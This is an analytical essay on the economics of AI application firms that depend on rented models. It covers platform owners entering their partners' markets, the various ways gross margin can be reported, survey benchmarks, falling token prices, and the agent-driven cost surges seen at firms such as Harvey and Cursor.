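Snowflake attributed much of the early improvement to larger volume discounts from the cloud companies. In return, it promised to spend money with them, including $2.5 billion with Amazon over five years from 2023. It has now promised to spend several billion dollars with Microsoft over five years, according to 杨 (2026) in *Snowflake 2027财年Q3营收增长43%至17.4亿美元* ("Snowflake's third-quarter revenue up 43% to $1.74 billion").

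Those commitments help explain why no cloud company has tried to push Snowflake out. Each earns money when a customer chooses Snowflake over its own product, and if one made Snowflake worse on its cloud, customers could move to another. Customers also have reason to stay with Snowflake because their data and years of saved queries are already there. 杨 reports that existing customers spent 29% more than a year earlier, and that 906 of them had each spent over $1 million in twelve months.

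The recent fall in margin may matter more to application firms than the long rise. On Snowflake's December 2026 results call, investors asked about the low margins on AI work, and executives answered that getting customers to use the AI products came first, according to 金融界's report of the call, *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The company's new full-year margin forecast is 73.5% (EconoTimes, *Snowflake Raises Fiscal 2027 Product-Revenue Guidance to $6.232 Billion*, 2026). Snowflake can afford low margins on AI because it adds AI to a profitable product, while a firm that sells only AI has no other profits to offset them.

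### How often platform owners enter their partners' markets

The case histories cover famous conflicts, so they make conflict look more certain than it is. To measure how often a platform owner competes with its partners, Zhu and Liu tracked 163,853 products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had begun selling 3% of them itself. If that rate stayed constant, Amazon would begin selling about 17% of them within five years.

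Amazon was more likely to compete with sellers whose products were expensive, sold well and were cheap to ship. With other factors held equal, the odds of entry were 25% higher for products with an average rating above four stars than for unrated ones. The odds were about a tenth lower for each extra answer a month that sellers gave to customers' questions. Zhu and Liu use those answers to measure the effort a product demands. Amazon either did not want to discourage that effort or did not want to do the work itself, but the data are not enough to tell which.

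Wen and Zhu listed 31 occasions between 2007 and 2015 when Apple released an app or feature that competed with outside developers on the iPhone. In 84% of those cases, Google entered the same market on Android, usually after Apple. This figure leaves out the app markets that both companies stayed out of, so it is not a rate of entry like Amazon's. But it suggests that when one platform owner takes up a function, its rival is likely to follow.

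Intel held back more than Amazon did. Gawer and Henderson (2007) studied the company from the inside, so they give no entry rate and no estimate of partners' sales or prices. As Zhu and Liu summarise their findings, Intel competed with makers of complementary products only where those products contained new interfaces to its platform, and even then it organised itself to signal that it wanted its partners to make money. Zhu and Liu suggest that Intel held back because partners had to spend heavily on designs that worked only with its chips, and would not have done so if they expected Intel to take the market. Sellers on Amazon made few such investments. Centrino shows that Intel's restraint had limits.

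### What entry did to the partners

Amazon's entry helped buyers but hurt the original sellers. Zhu and Liu matched each product Amazon had entered with a similar one it had not. The products Amazon entered had about the same prices, $1.84 cheaper shipping and a 57% lower sales rank. A lower rank means more units sold, counting sales by all sellers, including Amazon. Among unaffected products, more than 40% of the original sellers stopped offering the product, and the rate was 6 percentage points higher where Amazon had entered. Affected sellers also cut the number of products they listed by 24% relative to other sellers.

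Developers also react before a platform's owner enters their market. Wen and Zhu treated Apple's entry into three iPhone app markets (flashlights, podcasts and tools that lock a phone to one app) as a warning to Android developers that Google might follow, and compared the threatened apps with others in the same category. Developers released 5.1% fewer updates for the threatened apps and raised their prices by 1.8%. They shifted effort to their other apps, which got 4% more updates. Developers whose threatened app was already popular instead updated it 7.8% more, perhaps to compete with Google or to attract an offer from it.

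Google's release of its Photos app in May 2015 seems to contradict this. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2016) compared 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps for three months before and after the release. The chance that a photography app released a major update in a given month rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to the entertainment apps, when the average for all apps was under 2%. User reviews also increased, and Foerderer and colleagues infer that Google had drawn attention to the whole category. But they identified major updates by words such as "new" and "feature" in developers' notes, three months is too short to see who went out of business, and an app maker can release more updates while losing its market.

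The newest and broadest study, Leyden's *Sherlocking* (2026), examined 23 occasions when Apple entered a market in its own App Store between 2016 and 2021, using similar Android apps for comparison. It found no significant effect in many of the markets. On average, though, prices rose by $0.70, mainly because the share of apps that were free fell by almost 10 percentage points. That share fell much more when Apple built the function into the phone's operating system (16.5 points) than when it released a separate app that people had to choose (1.6 points).

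Leyden found no clear change in the number of apps leaving the store, but he notes that keeping an abandoned app there costs almost nothing. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) also finds that the effect differs by platform, with Apple's own apps helping outside developers on the iPhone and Google's not helping those on Android.

The operating-system result is the worrying one for companies built on rented AI models. When a provider trains a function into its model, every customer of that model gets it without choosing it, as phone users get a built-in feature. If the provider releases a separate product instead, it has to win users one at a time.

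### What to check on an AI firm

The histories point to five conditions. These come from a handful of cases, some chosen because they ended badly, so the table is better suited to ranking firms than to predicting any one firm's future.

| Condition | What to check on an AI firm | Earlier firms |
|---|---|---|
| A second supplier already in use | Share of last month's requests that another provider's model answered | Snowflake had three clouds; Tweetbot had only Twitter |
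| The supplier earns more by supplying the firm than by replacing it | The firm's model bill per customer, against the price of the provider's own product | Microsoft needed PC makers; local phone companies did not need Covad |
| Terms that the supplier cannot change at will | End date, notice period, price protection and any ban on competing products in the contract | Twitter rewrote its rules; a court ended the leasing of switches |
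| Customers who belong to the firm | Share of customers who find, log in to and pay for the product without the provider | Dell sold direct; Zynga's players were Facebook's users |
| Work the supplier would rather not do | Staff hours per customer on setup, questions and corrections | Amazon avoided products that needed many answers |

The first two conditions seem to matter most, and one can make up for the lack of the other. PC makers could get Windows only from Microsoft, but Microsoft did not sell computers. Snowflake's suppliers all had competing products, but it could move work among them. The Twitter apps met neither condition and lost all their business. Zynga lost most of its original business, and the carriers that leased whole lines lost theirs when the rule changed. Covad also met neither condition, and it kept going only because its bondholders took the loss and the law still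 made the incumbents lease out bare copper lines.

Contract terms matter too, because a platform owner that enters its partners' market also sets the rules there. According to *Competing with the platform* (2024), this gives the owner an authority that no competitor has in an ordinary market.

The example firm fails the first check because it uses only one provider. It does better on the second, because the provider collects $50 a month for each of the firm's customers and would collect only $20 by selling to them directly. The provider would have little reason to take them over unless it expected them to use far fewer tokens or thought that dealing with them directly was worth the lost revenue. Still, Facebook was collecting 30% of Zynga's sales when it negotiated the freedom to make its own games.

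## Working out the real gross margin

Zynga kept its published gross margin high by leaving Facebook's share of sales out of its revenue. AI application firms have at least as much freedom. Most are private, and nobody has to audit the margin a founder shows to investors. The formula itself is simple:

gross margin = (revenue − direct costs) ÷ revenue

For the example firm this gives 40%, but its managers could defend several other figures without changing a single payment.

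### Free and trial users

Suppose 15,000 people try the example firm's product each month and use 2 million tokens each. At $5 per million tokens, the trials cost $150,000. If the managers book that as marketing, the reported margin stays at 40%. If they book it as a direct cost, the margin is (1,000,000 − 500,000 − 100,000 − 150,000) ÷ 1,000,000, or 25%, although the firm has the same amount of cash either way.

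Counting the cost of trials as marketing is reasonable when they win customers the way advertising does. If one trial user in ten subscribes, the firm spends $100 to win each customer and, at $40 a month, earns it back in two and a half months. The case is weaker for a permanent free service, because many of its users will never pay and their cost recurs every month. Dropbox, which sells online storage, counts the cost of its free users' files as a direct cost.

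Perplexity, an AI search engine, had $34 million of revenue in 2024 and spent at least $57 million on AI models, Amazon's cloud and other web services, according to The Information, a technology news site that saw the company's financial statements. That spending included $33 million on users who did not pay. According to The Deep Dive (2025), which summarised the report that May, Perplexity booked the $33 million as research and development and showed a gross margin of 60%. Counting that money as a direct cost would have made the margin negative.

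A 60% margin on $34 million of revenue implies direct costs of about $13.6 million. Adding $33 million brings them to $46.6 million and the margin to about −37%. The margin may have been even lower, since this calculation leaves out at least $10 million of the model and web spending. Some of that may have been real research, but answering a free user's question is the same work as answering a subscriber's. Cash flow would have given investors a clearer warning, as The Information also reported that Perplexity burned about $65 million that year.

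In April 2026 The Information reported that the coding tool Cursor had a gross margin of −23% in the quarter to January and that the margin had only recently turned positive. It also named Cursor as a start-up that books part of its model use as marketing. 祝, in the LatePost investigation, puts the margin for that quarter at about −31% once free users are included. Cursor was therefore spending $1.23 on direct costs for each dollar of revenue, or $1.31 with free users. Free users cost it about 8 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with 97 cents at Perplexity, so most of Cursor's gross loss came from paying customers.

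In early 2026 Kuse, a Chinese start-up that sells an AI workspace, was adding more than 10,000 users a day and giving each of them trial credits worth several dollars. At $3 each, the credits would come to about $900,000 a month. A few months earlier its founder, Wu Xiankun, had claimed annualised revenue of over $10 million, or roughly $830,000 a month, though he has since questioned what that number meant. Kuse has never raised outside money, so it had no investors' cash to cover the gap. Wu held back sign-ups and reworked the pricing until the margin was slightly positive. OiiOii, another start-up in Zhu's investigation, also slowed its growth after finding that many new users had come only for the free credits.

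### Whose revenue it is

A firm that resells a service must decide how much of each sale to record as revenue. Under accounting rules, this depends on whether the firm controls the service before the customer receives it. A firm that does records the whole price (gross), while one acting as an agent records only its fee (net). Accountants can reasonably disagree about which treatment applies.

OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue from sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of tokens this way, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of a sale through Microsoft, about 20 cents on the dollar, according to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Both methods are allowed, but they give very different revenue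 for similar sales.

The choice between gross and net booking can raise or lower an application firm's margin. Suppose the example firm lets heavy users buy $200,000 of extra tokens at cost. If it books those sales gross, revenue rises to $1.2 million and direct costs to $800,000, so the margin falls to 33%. If it books them net, they add nothing to revenue or direct costs, and the margin stays at 40%.

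Sales through a middleman have the opposite effect. If the firm sold everything through an online marketplace that kept 20%, it would receive $800,000 and have $200,000 left after direct costs. Its gross margin would be 25% if it counted only what it received as revenue, but it could still report 40% if it counted the full price and put the commission under marketing, as Anthropic does.

### Discounts, credits and engineers

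Discounts to customers lower the margin faster than many founders expect. If the example firm cuts its price by 20%, to $80, while its cost per customer stays at $60, its margin falls from 40% to 25%. It then has to sell twice as many subscriptions to make the same gross profit.

Discounts from suppliers have the opposite effect and can be temporary. A 40% introductory discount would cut the example firm's model bill to $300,000 and raise its margin to 60%. Cloud companies also give start-ups credits toward their bills. If credits covered the whole model bill and the firm recorded only what it spent in cash, its margin would be 90%. When the credits ran out, it would fall back to 40%.

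Credits may help explain the very high gross margins of some small AI firms. Standard Metrics, which collects start-ups' financial results for their investors, found gross margins of 94% to 99% in 2025 among the top quarter of AI firms with $1 million to $20 million in annualised revenue. That leaves one to six cents of each dollar for models, hosting and support. Some of these firms may need very few tokens, but margins would look just as high if firms paid for models with credits or recorded the expense elsewhere in their accounts. Among AI firms with more than $20 million in annualised revenue, Standard Metrics saw "some cracks" in the margins.

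It can also be unclear which staff costs belong in gross margin. Half the companies in a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ planned to place more engineers with customers, and SaaStr (2026), a publication for software founders, reports that 38% described those engineers mainly as a source of revenue. Such a firm may book their pay as a selling cost, even if customers cannot use the product without them. Counting five engineers at $20,000 a month each as a cost of delivering the product would take ten points off the example firm's gross margin.

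| Treatment of the example firm's month | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | 40% |
| Trial users' tokens counted | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | 25% |
| $200,000 of tokens resold at cost, booked gross | $1,200,000 | $800,000 | 33% |
| The same tokens booked net | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | 40% |
| 20% marketplace commission booked as marketing | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | 40% |
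| Only the money received from the marketplace counted | $800,000 | $600,000 | 25% |
| 40% introductory discount on tokens | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | 60% |
| Credits covering the whole model bill | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 90% |

A comparison of two firms should use the strictest version for both. It should count every user's tokens at the price the firm will pay once discounts and credits end, and count as revenue only the money that reaches the firm. If trials work as marketing, the firm can show that separately by reporting how many people subscribed. For a firm with free users, the simplest check is to add up all its model and hosting costs, however its accounts classify them, and divide by revenue. Perplexity's costs on this measure were at least 168% of its revenue in 2024.

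### What other firms report

Surveys give averages for comparison, but they have the same problems. The most recent large one is ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report*, which in the second quarter of 2026 surveyed about 305 executives at software companies that build AI products. The average margin on those products was 45% in 2025, and the executives expected 53% in 2026 and 59% in 2027. SaaStr attributes the improvement to cheaper computing, routing and larger scale, not to stronger pricing power. Among companies that charge by use, 84% pass at least some of the token bill on to customers.

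Many of those companies sold software before they sold AI, so the average may overstate margins at firms that sell only an AI application. ICONIQ's previous survey, from December 2025, gives a separate figure for applications, which Upstarts Media's *Startups Are Learning What AI Profits Look Like* (2026) reports as 33% in 2024, 38% in 2025 and an expected 45% in 2026. According to SaaStr, most of the 300 or so respondents worked at companies with less than $100 million in revenue, and 85% of the companies had headquarters in North America. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (2026) discloses that ICONIQ had invested in some of them.

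Bessemer's figures come from a much smaller group, 20 successful AI start-ups that Bennett, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) picked for *The State of AI 2025*, including Perplexity and Cursor. The well-known 25% average gross margin covers only the ten fastest-growing, which reached about $40 million of annualised revenue in their first year of sales. The others grew more slowly and averaged about 60%. According to a footnote in Bessemer's slides, *State of AI* (Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues, 2025), margins in the fast group were often negative.

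| Group | Latest actual margin | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI products at software companies, spring 2026 survey | 45% in 2025 | 53% in 2026, 59% in 2027 |
| AI applications only, December 2025 survey | 38% in 2025 | 45% in 2026 |
| Bessemer's ten fastest-growing start-ups, 2025 | about 25% | none |
| Bessemer's slower-growing start-ups, 2025 | about 60% | none |
| Mature software companies | 70% to 80% | none |

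The forecasts deserve some suspicion. In the spring survey, application companies expected a 60% gross margin in 2027, 22 points above the 2025 figure from the December survey. The two surveys had different respondents, which may explain part of the gap. Executives also tend to report the margin their accounts show. If they did so here, someone at the example firm would have answered 40% and left out the trial users.

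On these figures, the example firm's reported margin is about average for an AI application, but counting its trials makes the margin about level with that of Bessemer's fast growers.

### The case for ignoring a low margin

a16z argued in August 2025 that low margins early on do not show that a business is unsustainable. Critics had made the same complaint about Amazon and Netflix, then about Uber and DoorDash, and investors who listened missed some of the most valuable companies in technology. In its view the numbers that matter are how many free users become paying ones, how many customers stay, and whether they spend more over time.

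a16z also explains how it expects margins to rise. Companies can limit use by the few customers who consume the most, charge by use above a limit, and route easy requests to cheaper models. They can also sell to large companies, add products such as hosting that cost little to provide, and eventually train their own models. a16z expects competition among model providers to keep prices down. It accepts that low margins will sometimes kill a company, and that a business whose margins stay low deserves a lower valuation.

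a16z had a financial interest in this argument because it was an investor in Cursor. In April 2026 it was about to co-lead a new funding round at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Cursor In Talks to Raise $2 Billion at Over $50 Billion Value* (2026). Two months later SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock, Fortune (2026) reported. a16z was therefore right that an investor can earn an excellent return despite a negative margin. But the sale would end Cursor's independence, a poor result for customers who wanted an independent supplier or founders who hoped to stay independent.

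### How earlier companies raised their margins

a16z's four precedents are a mixed group. Dropbox and Snowflake are closer to AI application firms, because both rented their main input from large cloud companies. istock.tw, a site that tabulates company accounts, gives Snowflake's margin on all its sales, which is about ten points below the adjusted product figure that the company prefers.

| Company | Earlier gross margin | Later gross margin | Main reason for the change |
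|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 23% in 2004 | 49% in 2024 | Cloud computing, advertising and fees from outside sellers |
| Netflix | 27% in 2012 | 46% in 2024 | Higher prices, and programme costs shared by more subscribers |
| DoorDash | 22% in 2018 | 53% in 2020 | Payment and support costs fell relative to the value of orders |
| Uber | 49% in 2019 | 40% in 2023 | Different bookkeeping, including full British fares as revenue |
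| Dropbox | 33% in 2015 | 67% in 2017 | Moved files from Amazon's cloud to its own machines |
| Snowflake | 59% in the year to January 2021 | 68% in the year to January 2024 | Larger discounts from cloud companies |

Uber does not fit the argument as a16z presents it. Its gross margin fell, yet it made its first annual operating profit in 2023 because its other costs had shrunk relative to sales. Amazon's original business of reselling goods never earned high margins, but the company added other businesses that did.

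Netflix's history is a better precedent for the danger of depending on suppliers than for the remedy. The film and television studios that supplied it launched rival services and took back popular shows, and Netflix replaced many of those shows with its own. A show costs the same whether one million or one hundred million people watch it, so each new subscriber lowered Netflix's cost per subscriber, but the example firm's model bill grows in step with its customers.

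A list of famous winners also leaves out the companies whose margins never recovered. In 2017 MoviePass, an American cinema subscription, cut its price to $9.95 a month while paying cinemas close to full price for most tickets. The average ticket cost about $9, so a subscriber who saw two films a month cost MoviePass about $18, and losses grew as more people joined. Customers liked the product, and MoviePass had more than three million of them at its peak. In June 2018 AMC, the largest cinema chain, started its own subscription at $19.95, and MoviePass shut down in September 2019. Like an AI application firm, MoviePass sold unlimited or nearly unlimited use of something whose price a supplier set.

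### Which of these methods a renter can use

Bulk discounts helped Snowflake because three cloud companies wanted its business. A 10% discount would raise the example firm's margin from 40% to 45%, but its provider would have to agree to it. Where one supplier is well ahead, even large buyers may get no discount. 祝 reports that after ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.0, it charged one yuan per second of video with little discount for volume, and application firms made a margin of only about 30% on their paying customers. Once they counted the cost of free trials and payments to promoters, almost none had a positive margin.

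A firm can limit heavy users without its supplier's consent. Suppose 1,000 of the example firm's 10,000 customers use half of all its tokens, 50 million each. Each of them pays $100 a month and costs $260 to serve, so the firm loses $160 a month on each. Capping them at 20 million tokens would save $150,000 a month and raise the margin to 55%, if none of them left. Cursor had this problem on a larger scale. Newcomer reported in 2025 that Cursor's worst losses came from a subset of individual developers who used far more than their subscriptions covered, while its contracts with companies had much better margins.

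Routing could do more. If the firm sent 60% of its tokens to a model priced at 50 cents per million, the model bill would fall from $50 per customer to $23, and the margin would rise to 67%. *7 Ways to Handle Your AI Gross Margin Problem* (Rajaram, 2026) reports that the personal finance company Silvia replaced most frontier models with its own router and models, and that work that had cost about $5,000 now costs about 97% less. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, has turned some repeated agent steps into ordinary code that needs no model. Both changes took engineering effort, and the results may not be typical, because Rajaram, an investor who has backed hundreds of start-ups, is describing companies that were willing to talk about them.

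Cheaper tokens are the least certain route, because the supplier decides how much of the saving to pass on. Anthropic told investors that it expected its gross margin to rise from about 50% in 2026 to 77% by 2028, according to Patience. If its prices stayed the same, its cost of serving each dollar of sales would have to fall from about 50 cents to 23 cents, and Anthropic would keep all of the saving. ICONIQ's respondents were counting on some of the same savings to raise their own margins. Both could be right if costs fall fast enough, but any savings Anthropic keeps won't raise the respondents' margins.

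Cursor tried nearly everything on a16z's list. By April 2026 it had a slight positive margin, which Sacra attributes to Cursor's own model, Composer, and cheaper routing. It made money on large companies, which supplied about 60% of its revenue, but still lost money on individual developers. This is decent evidence that the methods work, at least for a firm with annualised revenue in the billions.

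The blogger ethanding, citing unnamed sources close to the company, argues in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* that Cursor made a small gross profit for at least its first year of reselling model use, contrary to the common view that it lost money from the start. In this account, Cursor's margin then turned negative because Anthropic priced Claude Code so that developers paid about a fifth as much per token as Cursor did. This is broadly consistent with Newcomer's account. Heavy users made the flat subscription expensive for Cursor, and Anthropic's cheaper product made it hard to charge them more.

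If ethanding is right, a low margin can mean either that a firm is young or that it is losing its bargaining position. How the margin changes over time helps to show which. An improvement while the supplier's prices and discounts stay the same comes from the firm's own work, but one that depends on the supplier cutting its prices can be reversed if the supplier raises them again.

The example firm's best options are routing and usage limits, since it can start both without asking its provider. Sending trial users to the cheaper model as well would cut their monthly cost from $150,000 to $15,000. Together with routing for paying customers, this would bring the margin to about 65%, even with trials counted. But people deciding whether to subscribe would then be judging the product by its weaker model.

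## Forecasting the model bill and choosing how to charge for it

Routing could lift the example firm's margin to about 65% if next year's customers use the product as this year's do and token prices stay the same, but neither condition is likely to hold. Token prices fell steeply in 2026, yet the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, went from healthy to deeply negative in about half a year because its product used so many more tokens.

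### Three numbers that multiply

The monthly model bill for one customer is

model bill = tasks per customer × tokens per task × price per token

The example firm's average customer asks 500 questions a month, each using about 20,000 tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that customer's model bill is $50 a month. The bill is the product of these three numbers, so a fall in one can hide a rise in the others. Suppose tokens per customer triple while the token price falls by a third. Each customer now uses 30 million tokens a month at $3.33 per million, which costs $100. The firm's model bill doubles to $1,000,000, other direct costs add $100,000, and revenue is still $1,000,000, so the gross margin is −10%.

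Token use triples if customers ask 50% more questions and each answer takes twice as many tokens. Spread evenly over a year, that is growth of just under 10% a month, while token prices fall a little over 3% a month. The margin would reach zero in the eleventh month, though a manager who watched only the price list would have seen only falling prices.

The bill stays level only if the price per token falls by two-thirds when token use triples, or by 95% when it rises twentyfold. The table shows the example firm's margin if it keeps charging $100.

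| Tokens per customer | Price falls by a third | Price falls by 80% | Price falls to one-thirteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 times as many | −10% | 60% | 78% |
| 10 times as many | −243% | −10% | 52% |
| 20 times as many | −577% | −110% | 13% |

### How fast prices are falling

The last column shows the current cost trend for a fixed level of ability. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which in January 2025 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science at about 30 cents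 a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, scored as well for a small fraction of that.

An application firm gets this rate only if it holds quality fixed and switches whenever a cheaper adequate model appears. Firms whose customers expect the best model available pay different prices.

| Model, autumn 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Repeated input | Output |
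|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Prices at the top of the range have moved slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the previous version's price as $10 and $50, which makes the new price a 20% cut. OpenAI made the same cut between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Opus models, one step below Fable, stayed at $5 and $25 from Opus 4.5 through Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide from eesel, which sells customer-service software.

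Prices fell most for the cheapest models. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. The price of the middle model, Terra, fell by 20%, and the price of the strongest, Sol, did not change. GPT-6 Luna launched in September at $0.10 and $0.50, according to Franzen (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*. Within two months, the price of the cheapest tier had fallen by at least 90% while its benchmark results improved.

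OpenAI attributed the July cut to years of efficiency work. The gains it listed, a 20% lower cost of serving Sol and over 15% more efficient token generation, would together come to around 30%, so competition probably accounts for some of the rest of the cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that customers had become much more interested in price and that OpenAI faced pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

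Price cuts on the cheapest models save relatively little for a firm that already sends its easy work to a cheap model. The example firm, which sends 60% of its tokens to a model at 50 cents per million, pays $23 per customer, and $20 of that is for the 40% that still goes to the frontier model. Moving the 60% to GPT-6 Luna, at about 14 cents per million if nine tokens in ten are input, would save about $2, the same as a 10% cut in the frontier price.

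The price firms pay per token has been falling faster than frontier list prices. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites data from Ramp, which issues company payment cards, showing a 41% fall in the effective price per token between March and early September. Some of that fall comes from customers choosing cheaper models. According to Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, frontier models' share of tokens slipped from 53% in August to the mid-40s as companies made smaller models the default. Tunguz also reports that token use rose by 50% from July. The price fall and the growth in use can't be multiplied to estimate the change in spending, because one is measured from March and the other from July. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, warns that no single token price captures all activity, although the two public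 indexes he charts, one of them Ramp's, both dropped sharply.

Estimates of how fast model prices are falling range from hardly at all to very steeply, depending on the measure. For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026), at Oxford, collected more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices fell about 10% a year when Zhu followed each model over time, as statistical agencies do for software, and about 52% a year when ability was held constant. Even the 52% decline is far slower than Epoch's thirteenfold rate, probably because Epoch counts only the cheapest model that reaches the score. The price per completed task had stopped falling. Zhu also found that leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimated annual decline by two-thirds, so both Zhu's 52% and Epoch's figure are too uncertain for precise budgeting.

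Some prices also come with an end date, so a forecast should use the price that will apply in each month. In August, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a cut to $4 for input and $20 for output, a promotion guaranteed only until 21 November. OpenAI later gave 30 November as the last day. If the old price then returned, a firm still using the model would pay 25% more for input and 50% more for output. OpenAI's fastest service for its newest models costs three times the standard rate through February 2027 and six times from 1 March.

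### Why each task takes more tokens

An agent usually resends the earlier material at every step, so its token use grows faster than the number of steps. A single question about the lawyer's 20,000-token contract sends the contract once and gets back perhaps 1,000 tokens. Suppose instead that an agent takes ten steps, and that each step writes 1,000 tokens and looks up another 1,000 tokens of text, all of which the next step must read. The requests then grow by 2,000 tokens each time, from 20,000 to 38,000, and total 290,000 tokens.

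The bill rises by less than that, because providers charge less for input they have recently processed and stored. The table uses GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, including the $10 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for input it stores for half an hour.

| | One question | Ten-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 20,000 tokens, $0.16 | 38,000 tokens, $0.38 |
| Repeated input | none | 252,000 tokens, $0.10 |
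| Output | 1,000 tokens, $0.04 | 10,000 tokens, $0.40 |
| Total | 21,000 tokens, $0.20 | 300,000 tokens, $0.88 |
| Average price per million tokens | $9.52 | $2.93 |

The agent uses 14 times as many tokens as the question and costs 4.4 times as much, so the average price per token is 69% lower even though the price list hasn't changed. A firm that moved its customers from questions to agents would see its average token price fall while its model bill more than quadrupled. A forecast therefore needs separate figures for new input, repeated input and output. The discount on repeated input depends on how the firm's engineers build the product, because a change near the start of a message usually means that everything after it counts as new. Long requests can also cost more per token. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens for short requests and $20 for long ones.

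Harder tasks need more steps, and models that can do them tend to think for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this creates a lasting cost, because a provider can spread the cost of training over many users but must pay for each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks are expensive at first but disputes that they stay expensive. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds, so a firm that chose the model with the lower price per token would have paid more overall.

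Epoch AI also gives reasons why the fall in prices might slow. Models below some size may not be capable general agents, and small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle. These models may also do better on benchmarks than on real work, in which case the measured price falls would be too steep. This matters to an application firm because a cheaper model that matches the old one on a science exam may still miss a termination clause in a contract.

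Average costs hide large differences between runs. Rajaram quotes a manager at the billing company Chargebee who has seen one agent run cost ten times as much as another for the same user a day apart. Many models let the firm choose how much effort to spend on an answer, and eesel reports that with Claude Opus 5 this setting affects the bill more than the choice of model does. A firm that records the cost of each run can see which customers and tasks are driving the growth in its bill, while the monthly invoice shows only the total.

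### Harvey's first half of 2026

Harvey, which investors value at $15.6 billion, updated its AI agents in March 2026, and customers' use of them jumped. Its gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to −50% by June, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). The margin figures come from a person familiar with the matter. Harvey declined to comment on its finances but says its token use has risen twentyfold this year. The margin turned positive again only after August, when Harvey released its own model, built on an open-weight one, and made other changes to how it uses AI.

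As Harvey's margin fell from 50% to −50%, its direct costs rose from 50 cents to $1.50 per dollar of revenue. Those costs tripled relative to revenue while its token use multiplied by twenty, so Harvey must have paid much less per token in June than in January. How much less depends on three things it has not published: its other direct costs, its revenue growth, and how much of the twentyfold rise, which it described in September, had happened by June.

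| Assumptions | Rise in model bill | Cost per token in June, as a share of January's |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue flat, all direct costs are tokens, tokens up 20 times | 3 times | 15% |
| Same, but other direct costs are 10 cents per dollar of revenue | 3.5 times | 18% |
| Same, but revenue doubled | 7 times | 35% |
| Same, with revenue doubled and tokens up only 10 times by June | 7 times | 70% |

Cost per token therefore fell by between 30% and 85%. OpenAI's big price cut on Luna came at the end of July, too late to explain the fall. Cheap repeated input is a likelier cause, because switching from questions to agents lowers the average price even when list prices stay the same, as in the ten-step example. Harvey may also have moved some work to cheaper models or negotiated discounts.

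On the first row's assumptions, Harvey's cost per token fell by 85%, but it would have had to fall by 95% for Harvey to keep its margin. Its clients cannot have paid in proportion to their extra use, because a firm that bills tokens at cost plus a mark-up cannot reach a margin of −50%, however much its customers use. Harvey must have been absorbing most of the cost of the growth, at a time when both OpenAI and Anthropic had started charging large companies for usage on top of their subscription fees.

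Harvey's case is extreme, but it shows how little warning a firm can get. A firm cannot wait for next year's cheaper models if one popular feature can eliminate its margin within a quarter or two.

### How much further providers could cut

Application firms often hope that competition will force providers to lower their prices. Whether prices can keep falling depends on what providers earn now, and Anthropic has been the best-documented case since it filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* highlights the most striking figure in the filing, an 85% margin. If that were the company-wide gross margin, Anthropic would have a lot of room to cut prices.

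The company's other figures suggest that the 85% margin leaves out most of its spending on computing. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter and earned 1.72 times as much in revenue, so computing took about 58 cents of each dollar, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. An 85% margin leaves only 15 cents for all costs, so it must exclude more than two-thirds of the computing. The excluded part is probably training and research, and the figure most likely measures what Anthropic earns on answering customers' requests. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had used data on computing to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, and Anthropic had told investors to expect about 50% for the year.

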